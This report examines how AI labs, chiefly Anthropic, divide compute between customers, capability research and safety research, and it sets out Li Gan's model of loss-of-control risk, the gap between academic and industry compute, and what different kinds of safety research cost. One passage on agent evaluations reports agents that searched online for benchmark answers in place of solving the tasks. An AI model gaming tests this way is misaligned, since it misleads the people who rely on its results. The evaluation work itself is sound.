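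A good part of the uncertainty comes from Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI. Tom's Hardware lists it as worth up to $120.5 billion and running into 2029. Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity. That is about $37 billion a year, well above the $15 billion that Epoch AI reported earlier in 2026, so the deal has apparently grown. But either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic's contract with Google, by contrast, requires it to pay at least $114.5 billion by July 2033 whether or not it uses the computing power, unless Google seriously breaches the agreement.

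Reuters reported that about 80% of the $518 billion was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The $518 billion is therefore a better guide than the $807 billion to what Anthropic must pay, though the company has signed more contracts since. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. In the second quarter, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of about $22 billion a year.

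These contracts may affect outside researchers as well as investors. A cloud company that has promised its chips to a lab until 2033 or 2034 can't rent chips to a university unless it adds more. But a lab that has to pay for chips it turns out not to need would have a reason to let others use them cheaply. Which effect is larger depends on future demand for AI.

### The compute that safety teams get

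Anthropic has given one figure for safety, outside the prospectus. In September 2026 it published three measures of its own AI development, including how it divides its compute. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that both figures come from one week, 13 to 20 July.

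The 6% is a share of the compute used for AI research, which excludes the compute that serves customers. If research takes between 66% and 73% of Anthropic's compute, the 6% is about 4% of the total. The 66% is Tom's Hardware's estimate, and the 73% is everything not assigned to paying customers in the accounts.

Anthropic's compute cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter, or about $430 million a week. Safety research's four per cent share of that is about $17 million a week, which would come to nearly $900 million in a year. This estimate assumes that the week in July was typical and that a chip costs the same whoever uses it, and both could easily be wrong. Still, a small percentage of a frontier lab's compute can be a very large amount by outside standards.

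Anthropic calls the 6% conservative because it counted compute as capability work when the work advanced safety and capabilities equally. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), the safety category includes alignment (getting models to act as people intend), interpretability (studying how they work inside) and evaluation. Infobae also reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A team that reads a model's outputs for signs of deception, for example, might need many people but few chips. A low share of compute therefore doesn't prove that a lab neglects safety, though it would matter if the safety team lacked the compute to run its experiments.

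In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had already secured, over four years, to research on aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Gan cites the pledge but gives no figure for the compute the research received.

The words "secured to date" greatly limited the promise, because OpenAI's computing power was about to grow fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, a fifth of which is about 20,600. If OpenAI had set that many aside for safety and never added to them, they would have been 1.2% of the 1.74 million it had by December 2025. The promise would have been larger if "secured" also covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

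In a 2024 *Science* article that Gan cites, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since a budget includes salaries, and safety may take a larger share of Anthropic's staff than of its chips. The article's category is also broader. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

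Newer proposals deal with compute more directly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested in August 2026 that regulators require labs to devote minimum shares of their compute to serving customers and to safety research whose results they share openly. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that governments step in once automated AI research passes a risk threshold. Governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer, or to spreading existing AI more quickly. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, so they mostly recommend preparations that would be useful either way.

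Money alone wouldn't necessarily get safety teams more compute. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, many times its compute bill for the half-year, but it was still short of chips. Until suppliers deliver more chips, any extra compute for safety has to come from other uses.

### Who should give up compute for safety

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of this choice. In the model, a lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan assumes that the lab starts with 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, though he compares these shares with Anthropic's figures. A regulator who wants more safety research has to decide whether to take the compute from customers or from capability research.

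The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts, which takes 18 months at the starting shares. The lab's total compute doubles every six months, and the speed of capability progress is proportional to the square root of the compute spent on it. Halving the share for capability research therefore slows progress to about 71% of its normal speed at first. But it delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months, because the slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

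Researchers learn more when they have more safety compute, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the lab learns from models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. If that share rises from 5% to 14.8%, learning speeds up by about 36%, since 0.5 + 0.5 × √(14.8 ÷ 5) is about 1.36.

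The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan writes the risk per month as

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use for a month, and k is the danger of each step to a more capable one. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers by the same proportion. Slower progress gives researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also exposes people to each model along the way for longer.

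Taking compute from customers reduces their service but doesn't slow capability research. Gan treats the value of that service as proportional to the square root of customers' compute, so cutting their share of the lab's compute from 45% to 35.2% lowers the value by 11.5%, as √(35.2 ÷ 45) is about 0.885. He uses this loss as the limit in his main case. The cut frees 9.8 percentage points of the lab's compute, which raises the safety share from 5% to 14.8%.

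Taking compute from capability research does not affect customers' current service, but it delays the better models they would get. Customers may also wait longer for more compute. When the lab finishes its capability research, it can use those chips to serve customers, if the chips suit that work and there is demand for the service. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays that handover by 0.11 months, or about three days.

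To compare the options, Gan divides the reduction in risk by the loss to customers. At the 14.8% safety share, compute from capability research reduces risk by 25% more than the same amount from customers, because it also gives researchers extra time. Capability research should therefore give way if doing so costs customers less than 25% more than taking their compute directly. The result depends on how many of the chips from capability research can serve customers afterwards:

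| | All of them can | None of them can |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' share of compute after the period ends | 95% | 45% |
| Cost to customers of taking compute from capability research, compared with taking it from them | 68% higher | 6% lower |
| Who should give up compute | Customers | Capability research |

If customers' share after the period ends is above 63.5%, they gain enough from finishing early to justify giving up some service now. Otherwise, they lose little from a delay, so the lab should slow its capability research instead. If the regulator is willing to take more than about 30% of the value of customers' service, further compute should come from capability research whatever their share, because customers have so little left that every further cut hurts them badly.

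Gan applies the model to Anthropic and concludes that compute for safety research should come from capability research. When capability research starts with a larger share of compute, losing one percentage point slows it less, so the dividing line moves. Once its share exceeds 64% of all compute, capability research is the better source whatever happens to the chips afterwards. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers.

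But the 73% also includes free users, internal use and safety research. Tom's Hardware leaves out free users and estimates at least 66%. If 6% of that goes to safety, 62% is left for capability research and internal use together, which is below the line. The true share may be higher, because 66% is a minimum, but nobody outside the company knows how much to subtract for internal use. Gan acknowledges that the share could be below 64%. His conclusion about Anthropic is plausible, but the company's accounts don't establish it.

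The conclusion also depends on how Gan values customers' service in the model, which he says is a choice rather than an estimate. If the value of compute to customers diminishes more slowly than he assumes, his dividing line falls from 63.5% to 42.9%. Customers should then give up compute even if they can't use any more of it later.

The paper's starting probabilities of catastrophe are assumptions. Gan took 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and repeated the calculations with 25%. Among plans that take compute only from customers, the best he found gives safety more than a third of all compute at the start and gradually less after that. It reduces the probability from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Gan's model includes the assumption that safety research works well, so these results don't show that more safety compute would prevent a catastrophe. He set the effectiveness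 of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce the probability from 75% to 40%, another judgement from the same example. The answer to the question of who should give up compute is the same at both starting probabilities.

Gan's model doesn't include outside researchers, but the same reasoning applies to them. Chips that a lab lends to outsiders are unavailable to its customers and its own researchers, just like chips used by its safety team. Outsiders who ask for a lab's compute are therefore competing with everyone inside the lab, including the safety team.

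### Why outsiders can hardly verify a stated share

Anyone checking Anthropic's 6% figure would first have to decide what counts as safety research. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute for research: 6 for work that only improves safety, 84 for work that only improves capabilities, and 10 for work that improves both equally. Anthropic's rule would exclude the 10 shared units, giving a safety share of 6%. A lab that counted them as safety would report 16% for the same research.

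This leeway would matter more if a law set a minimum share. A company below the minimum could move compute into safety research or relabel some projects as safety research. Relabeling might not require lying, since some work serves both safety and capabilities. In Gan's model, this overlap is also the main problem for a regulator who has to fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works. A fixed rule does almost as well as one based on full knowledge when safety work doesn't improve capabilities, but it can leave the probability of catastrophe about 6 percentage points higher than necessary when safety work does.

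Monitoring chips would do little to show what share of computing power goes to safety research. Gan cites research showing that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, which would help to enforce a minimum share for customers. But training a model to refuse dangerous requests and training it to write better code are both fine-tuning, and they can look nearly identical to whoever owns the hardware. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to see the data or ask the researchers what the experiment was for.

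Anthropic's own figure rests on what Gan describes as best-effort labels for one week, which may not be typical. If a lab finished a large training run just before that week, or tested a new model for dangerous abilities during it, the safety share would be higher than usual. Figures for a whole year would be more informative, especially if the lab used the same definitions throughout.

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for independent auditors to assess their internal controls. The accord sets no amount of compute for safety research, as Gan points out, so an auditor could approve a company's controls without asking how many chips its safety team has.

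Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations to monitor measures such as the safety share, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators could look at individual experiments and challenge how they were labelled, which no one can do from public accounts. Comparing labs would also require the other labs to admit evaluators, and every lab to use the same rule for work that serves both purposes.

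## What university researchers have, and whether it limits them

The compute divide is the gap between the computing power that industry researchers and academic researchers can use. People who write about it often don't separate the claim that academics have much less compute from the claim that this changes what they study. There is good evidence for the first claim. The second is harder to show, because a university group may train no large models because it lacks chips, lacks engineers, or prefers to study something else.

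### How many GPUs academics can use

For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academics, about 60% of them PhD students, at 35 institutions in April 2024. They asked what each person could use for a project, rather than what their department owned. The typical researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then Nvidia's newest generation of data-centre GPU.

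Few could rent more, since 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Universities have a good reason to buy instead, because Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a machine with eight A100s costs under $200,000, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years costs about $650,000. But a group that owns one machine can't trade a year of its time for a week on 52 machines, so it can't run an experiment that needs hundreds of GPUs at once.

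University clusters have limits of their own. About 41% of the respondents couldn't run a job across several machines, so their largest experiment had to fit on one. Another complaint was the queue for GPUs, which one respondent said could last two or three days. Two-thirds rated their access at 3 or lower on a five-point scale, where a 3 meant they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted. That is probably true of most scientists with any equipment, so the two-thirds were not necessarily badly off.

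Khandelwal and colleagues found their respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups, so the percentages are rough. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) has a larger but older sample. It surveyed 312 people who work on language processing in July 2021, about a quarter of them in industry. Of the 229 who gave a rough number of GPUs available to them, 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people, or 6.6%, had more than 100 each and held 85.6% of the total of about 11,200, an average of about 640 each. The 88% with the fewest had an average of about five.

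The 85.6% is a share of what people said they could use, not a share of hardware. Two colleagues with access to the same 1,000-GPU cluster could each have answered 1,000, which would count the cluster twice in the total.

Lee and colleagues also compared companies with universities and found no significant difference in the number of GPUs. Researchers at large companies reported more overall, but a few people with very large numbers accounted for most of the gap. The groups were so small and the answers so uneven that a statistical test could easily have missed a real difference. Still, not everyone in industry is well supplied, since respondents at small companies had about as few GPUs as anyone.

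In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) compiled data on the hardware reported in 2021 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Teams with industry authors used hardware about five times as powerful, on average, as teams without them. About 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team, but others had no more than academics did. So the main divide in 2021 was between a minority of company researchers and everyone else.

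### Differences between universities

The gap has probably widened since. In *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate that computing capacity grows by about 18% a year at US universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. At those rates, capacity would grow 2.3-fold in five years at universities, 6-fold at the laboratories and 18-fold in industry. Epoch AI's growth rates for AI supercomputers are higher for both the public and private sectors, but the two sectors' rates also differ widely.

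Shu and colleagues' figure for universities covers roughly the top 50 US research universities, so it is little guide to the others, some of which have almost no computing power. A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s, which are gaming graphics cards. A respondent in Oman said that GPUs were hard to find anywhere in the Middle East, but a Swiss respondent was expecting a cluster of 10,000 H100s for the country's universities to share.

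A few American universities are also well supplied. Harvard's Kempner Institute has its own AI cluster. The University of Florida has 140 machines with A100s, which comes to 1,120 GPUs at the usual eight per machine, and Texas A&M is spending $45 million on a system with 760 Hopper GPUs. A student with access to one of these can plan experiments that the liberal arts professor can't. But at the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 2,300 times as much computing power as Texas A&M's 760 GPUs provide. University AI researchers also have to share GPUs with biologists, engineers and anyone else on campus who needs them.

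Two researchers at the same university can also have very different access. At Florida, a group pays $1,200 to use a GPU for five years, or about 3 cents an hour. Amazon's reserved price for an A100 in Khandelwal's comparison is about $1.86 an hour. The two GPUs may not be the same model, but the university's subsidy for power, cooling and staff probably explains most of the difference. Groups that pay more get more high-priority capacity, and can use up to nine times that amount when GPUs are idle. Princeton charges no hourly fee, but it also gives priority to groups that have helped pay for the hardware. These arrangements are good value for groups with grants, but groups without grants wait longer.

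### What it costs a university to train a small model

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested the common belief that academics can't pre-train language models. Their main example is Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. Its developers trained it on 64 GPUs for three days (192 GPU-days). Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that four A100 GPUs could repeat the training in 18 days (72 GPU-days) with no change to the model or the training recipe.

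Much of that saving came from software. With default settings, the same four A100s would have needed 41 days. Khandelwal and colleagues searched through combinations of known techniques, such as dividing the data structures used in training among the GPUs instead of keeping a full copy on each, which frees memory so the GPUs can process more text at a time. Four A100s with the best settings were faster than eight with default settings, which would have needed 21 days. A group with a good engineer can therefore train a model as fast as a group that has twice as many GPUs but uses default settings.

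The paper's title refers to a choice between money and time. The table uses the paper's training times and its hardware prices from September 2024. The cost per run is the machine's price × days per run ÷ 1,825, assuming the machine lasts five years (1,825 days) and is always in use.

| Machine | Price | Days to train Pythia-1B | Runs per year | Hardware cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 RTX 3090s | $4,000 | 109 | 3 | $240 |
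| 8 RTX 3090s | $21,000 | 30 | 12 | $340 |
| 4 A100s | $85,000 | 18 | 20 | $840 |
| 4 H100s | $130,000 | 8 | 46 | $570 |
| 8 H100s | $250,000 | 4 | 91 | $550 |

The cheapest machine also has the lowest hardware cost per run, partly because the RTX 3090 prices are second-hand, but it is slow. Suppose a student wants to know how ten different sets of training data would change a model's behaviour, which means training it ten times. This would take 40 days on eight H100s and about three years on two RTX 3090s. Few students or supervisors would accept waiting that long for the full results.

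The estimates are somewhat optimistic. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps and extrapolated, so a real run could take longer. The researchers also left out electricity, which would raise the cost of the slow machines most, because older chips generally do less work per watt.

Larger models quickly become impractical. Pythia-6.9B, with almost seven times as many weights as Pythia-1B, would take 170 days to train on four A100s or 32 days on eight H100s. More training data also makes training longer. OLMo-1B is about the size of Pythia-1B, but its developers trained it on ten times as much text, so four A100s would need about 180 days. Grok 4 took about 260,000 times as much computation as Pythia-1B. University groups can pre-train some small models, but they can't train anything close to the frontier.

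Most university researchers don't pre-train models at all. In the survey, 17% said they ran pre-training experiments with models of under a billion weights, while 70 to 80% used GPUs to fine-tune models, run them or train small ones. Khandelwal and colleagues think the field loses something as a result. Their example is CLIP, an influential image model from 2021. Researchers at first credited its performance mostly to one feature of its training, but a controlled comparison in 2023 found that this feature mattered less than they had thought. If more groups had been able to run such comparisons, someone might have found the mistake sooner, though one case isn't enough to establish that a lack of compute caused the delay.

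### Academia's share of large models

Besiroglu and colleagues examined about 650 notable machine-learning models (those that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time at some task). They called a model large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its period. Academic labs produced about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry teams without academic partners produced about 81% of large models. Of the 23 models released that year with more than a billion weights, industry alone produced 16 and academia alone produced one.

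This measure is relative. If companies increase their training compute tenfold and universities only double theirs, academic models can drop out of the top quarter while still being larger than any that universities trained before. The fall from 65% to 10% therefore shows that academic models fell behind the largest models of the day, but not that academics trained fewer or smaller models than before.

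Besiroglu and colleagues also counted words that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU", "billion" and "large-scale", in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% increase in these words was associated with a 1.73% decrease in the share of papers by academic-only teams. In language modelling, the decrease was 2.76%.

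The word count is a crude measure, since the list also includes "size", "memory" and "costs". More importantly, a paper with even one industry author doesn't count as academic-only. A professor who starts collaborating with Google on language models therefore lowers the academic-only share of that subfield without leaving it. The result could reflect academics working with companies as well as academics giving up on expensive topics.

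Researchers who can't train a large model can still study one that somebody else has released. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. That count includes papers by industry authors, so it doesn't measure how many academics switched to studying released models, but it does show how much research a single release can lead to. Besiroglu and colleagues expect academics to rely increasingly on such models. When companies choose which models to release, they partly decide what academics study.

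### Whether companies share less of their work

If companies train most of the large models, it matters more how much they publish about them. Besiroglu and colleagues sampled 565 NeurIPS papers and found 94 that presented new models. Code had been released for 69 of those 94 papers, or 73%, and for 81% of those with only academic authors.

The researchers estimated the effect of industry authorship using logistic regression, which works with odds. A release rate of 81.4% means odds of 0.814 ÷ 0.186, or about 4.4 to 1. They estimated that a paper with only industry authors has 21.9% of those odds, or about 0.96 to 1. That is a release rate of about 49%, which is 32 percentage points lower.

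With so few papers, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. If the academic rate is correct, the estimate's standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 20% to 80% for the industry rate, and at the top of that range companies would release code almost as often as universities. The sample also leaves out work that companies never submit to a conference, which they are probably more secretive about. The finding compares industry and academic authors regardless of how much compute they have, so it supports the worry about outside scrutiny only when combined with the evidence that companies train most of the large models.

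### Who gained and lost ground after 2012

In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed made the most ambitious attempt to separate cause from coincidence. In 2012 a neural network trained on GPUs won a well-known image-recognition contest, which surprised most researchers, and deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) soon took over much of AI. Ahmed and Wahed treated the sudden importance of GPUs as a natural experiment, because nobody had planned for it and it affected AI much more than other parts of computer science.

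"The De-democratization of AI" (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) uses 171,394 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at 10 AI conferences and 47 other computer-science conferences. For each AI conference, it estimates how many papers a group of institutions would have published if deep learning had not taken off. The method, generalized synthetic control, identifies trends shared by the non-AI conferences, measures how closely each AI conference followed them before 2012, and projects them forward, adjusting for the conference's size. The estimated effect is the actual number of papers minus the projection. If a group was projected to publish 30 papers and published 70, the estimated effect is 40.

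| Group | Effect on papers per AI conference per year | Effect when co-authors split the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | No clear effect | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | No clear effect | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

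A minus sign means a group published fewer papers than projected, though it may still have published more than before. In the first column, a paper co-written by researchers at Microsoft and Stanford counts fully for both groups. When co-authors share the credit, as in the second column, only the top 50 universities published more papers than projected.

Part of their gain came from working with companies. The number of papers that companies wrote with university researchers rose by about 41 per conference per year more than projected, while the number they wrote alone rose by only 8. Companies added about 26 joint papers with the top 50 universities and about 4 with those ranked 301 to 500. Ahmed and Wahed suggest that companies needed people who knew how to use their compute and data, and researchers at top universities had the skills but needed the resources. If so, some elite academics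 got around the compute divide by sharing a company's resources, which academics at lower-ranked universities had less chance to do.

### Whether compute was the cause

Something clearly changed in AI around 2012. Ahmed and Wahed applied the same method to software-engineering conferences and found no effect for the large technology companies. They also found none in AI when they set the date of the breakthrough to 2009. These results make it unlikely that the method produces large effects everywhere.

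But these tests don't isolate the effect of compute. Deep learning also made large datasets more valuable, created a shortage of trained researchers and attracted a lot of commercial money. Ahmed and Wahed describe how companies drew scientists away from universities with higher pay, and cite a count of 180 professors whom large firms hired from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. A department that lost its only deep-learning expert would publish fewer AI papers even if it had plenty of GPUs.

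Ahmed and Wahed also tested the role of compute specifically. Using OpenAI's estimates of how much computation the best-known AI models needed each year, they found that as this amount rose, companies published many more papers at AI conferences, top universities published a few more, and lower-ranked universities published fewer. But the estimates give only one number per year for the whole field, so they don't show how many GPUs any university had. If AI salaries rose in the same years, the test would attribute some of the effect of salaries to compute.

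A comparison of the words used in abstracts at two AI conferences found similar results for both. Large companies wrote more about deep learning, while lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods and computational cost. A lack of access to GPUs could explain both of the universities' emphases. Researchers may also use older methods because they learned them and stayed with them, but the interest in computational cost is harder to explain without a shortage of compute.

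Some academics do seem to train large models when they have the means, which is some of the better evidence that a lack of compute limits university researchers. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the largest self-supervised model (one that learns from unlabelled data) by an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which the team trained on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Chinese research organisations produced a notable fraction of the large models from outside industry, and China's government-sponsored labs get unusually generous funding and compute.

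These cases are few, and the groups involved had other advantages besides compute. A national laboratory also has staff who know how to run a supercomputer, and the Chinese labs had money to hire people. Besiroglu and colleagues list engineering expertise as a separate cause of the divide, because someone has to split the work across the chips and fix the failures that interrupt long training runs. PhD students usually work alone or in small teams, so giving a small university group 1,000 GPUs might achieve little unless it could also hire engineers.

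Academics' lack of interest could also explain part of the change. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that academic research is more varied than industry research, and that a small improvement to a well-studied method is worth more to a company with millions of customers than to a scientist looking for a new idea. An academic may reasonably decide that making language models slightly better is a job for companies.

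A shortage of compute is very likely one reason academics stopped producing the largest models, because training such a model requires so much compute. It is much less clear how far the shortage explains the broader shift in who publishes AI research and on which topics. Neither study can separate the effect of compute from those of talent, money and data.

### What researchers say holds them back

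Gelles and colleagues (2024) surveyed over 500 AI researchers for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The researchers said talent and data limited their work more than compute did. The exception was researchers who already used a lot of compute, who wanted more.

This can be reconciled with the survey by Lee and colleagues, in which 57% of respondents had been unable to run an experiment that mattered to one of their projects in the past year because they lacked computing power. A researcher might have to drop one experiment for lack of GPUs and still think that a good postdoc would help more than extra chips. The 57% may also be too high for the field as a whole, since people who are annoyed about GPUs are more likely to answer a survey about compute.

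The CSET result may also understate the problem because researchers plan projects around the compute they have. A student might want to know how a model's training data affects its honesty, work out that the experiment would take three years on her group's machine, and choose a project on prompts instead. If a survey asked her a year later what limits her research, she might say she needs better data, because her prompt experiments run easily on four GPUs. She would have chosen her topic because of limited compute, but her answer wouldn't show it. Lee and colleagues' question would also miss this, because it asked about experiments for projects that people already had.

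There are signs that researchers choose projects to suit the computing power they have. Khandelwal and colleagues write that academic groups often opt out of controlled experiments that involve pre-training because of the cost. In Lee's survey, researchers at small companies had among the fewest GPUs but seemed to have the least trouble running their experiments, presumably because they had chosen work that suited their equipment. The heavy users in the CSET survey also fit this explanation, since people working on large models are the most likely to notice that they need more chips.

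However, the same facts would also fit if researchers first decide what interests them and then obtain the compute it requires. Those who choose large models would end up with many GPUs and want more, while those who choose theory would need few and feel no shortage. In that case, most academics who say compute isn't their main problem are right. Surely compute shapes some researchers' interests and interests shape other researchers' compute, but a survey taken at one time can't show how often each happens. The idea of a hidden constraint also needs some care, because it can be used to treat every researcher who reports no shortage as evidence of one.

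Talent and compute are also hard to separate. Companies attract researchers partly because they have better computing facilities, so a university's shortage of talent may be an indirect effect of its shortage of chips. But more compute would solve that problem only if it persuaded people to stay, and companies can still offer them much higher pay.

Lack of compute has a more direct effect on checking other people's work than on starting new projects. A researcher can design a new project around four GPUs, but verifying a company's result may require repeating an experiment designed for hundreds. In Lee's survey, 34% said they were often or always unable to reproduce earlier results because they lacked computing power, and another 41% said this sometimes happened. Students had significantly more trouble than researchers at large companies. About 30% of all respondents had received requests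 from peer reviewers for experiments they couldn't afford.

A lottery could show how much compute changes what academics study. A programme with more suitable applicants for computing time than it can accept could choose among them at random and compare their work a few years later. If the winners moved to topics that need more compute and the losers didn't, a lack of compute had been limiting them, whatever they said in surveys. If both groups kept doing much the same research, the shortage mattered less than many academics believe. Before the draw, the organisers would also have to record what applicants planned to do and what they would do with unlimited compute.

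## How much compute different kinds of safety research need

Four GPUs are plenty for some kinds of safety research but far too few for others. Asking a finished model a set of questions might cost less than a dollar, while retraining a model like Grok 4 on different data would cost about a billion dollars.

### Putting questions to a finished model

Developers charge for their models by the token, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Text the model writes costs more than text it reads. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists prices from September 2025 that differ by a factor of more than 100. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40.

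Safety tests of this kind can be small. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured how often three models gave misaligned answers, meaning answers that conflict with what people want from the model. It put 168 questions to each model eight times, for a total of 1,344 answers per model. If the average answer were 500 tokens long, a test of that size would cost about $50 on Claude Opus 4.1 and 27 cents on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Using a second model to grade the answers might double the cost.

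It can be harder to know which model gave the answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap the weights behind a model's name without notice, so a researcher who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different model, no matter how many chips they have.

### Running agents through long tasks

An AI agent can make dozens of paid calls to a model during a long task, one for each step it takes. Kapoor and colleagues used nine models to run 21,730 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The attempts used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, an average of 115,000 tokens and $1.84 each.

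*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses a slightly larger version of the same data and puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. Many university groups could afford that. Costs rise when researchers want to compare agents or measure their reliability. Terminal-Bench, another benchmark in the paper, has 89 tasks and gives each agent five attempts at every task, since an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. Running ten agents five times each on the eight benchmarks would cost about $40,000.

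Kapoor and colleagues had expenses beyond model calls. A single benchmark can take weeks if the tasks run one after another, so the team wrote software that ran them in parallel on hundreds of rented virtual machines, which cut the time to hours. They also had to throw out all the results from one agent because they discovered, after paying for the runs, that test data had leaked into its instructions.

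Still, for $40,000 they found the kind of behaviour that safety researchers look for. They used a language model to search the agents' logs and found agents that looked for the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. A test score alone would not have shown either behaviour.

Evaluations will probably become more expensive as agents take on longer tasks, because a model usually rereads the record of its earlier steps before each new one. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, an agent that takes n steps reads 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total, which is 55,000 tokens for 10 steps and about 5 million for 100. At Claude Opus 4.1's price, that reading costs 83 cents for a 10-step attempt and $76 for a 100-step attempt, so testing one agent five times on each of 100 100-step tasks would cost about $38,000. Actual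 costs grow more slowly, because developers often discount text that the model has just read, and agents can summarise their records.

Cheaper models don't help evaluators much. On one science benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much to run. A business might sensibly choose o4-mini, but an evaluator who needs to know what GPT-5 would do has to pay to run GPT-5.

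### Training a model from scratch

Some safety methods change what a model learns, and the direct way to test them is to train a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a model stays ignorant of dangerous biology if its training data contains hardly any. The researchers came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They listed 6,178 technical terms, and their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the main training set. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns) on filtered and unfiltered data.

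The unfiltered model correctly answered 43% of a set of multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous biology. The filtered models got 34 to 37% right, and guessing would give 25%. On tests of general ability, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

Anyone can estimate the cost of such a run from the number of parameters and the number of tokens. When a model reads a token, it multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training therefore takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations. For 7 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, that comes to

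6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 2.1 × 10²² operations

An H100 can do almost 10¹⁵ operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, but chips in a real run are idle part of the time. If each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run takes about 14,600 chip-hours, or five months on four H100s.

The training runs by O'Brien and colleagues support that assumption. They took about 8.32 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, mainly because the software saved memory by recalculating some results instead of storing them. Each of their H100s did 5.58 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, including the recalculations. Counting only the 6 operations in the formula, each chip did about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second (5.58 × 10¹⁴ × 6 ÷ 8.32). Each run used 550 billion tokens and took 15,632 chip-hours, or about five days on 128 H100s.

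At $2.95 an hour, the H100 price for late November 2026 in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), the 14,600 chip-hours in the example cost about $43,000. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for the same week in October, a transaction price of $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53. The run would cost $40,000 at the transaction price and $51,000 at the advertised price.

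A model ten times larger, with 70 billion parameters, needs ten times the computation on the same data, which comes to 146,000 chip-hours, or $430,000. Developers normally train larger models on more data, and using ten times the data would raise the cost to $4.3 million.

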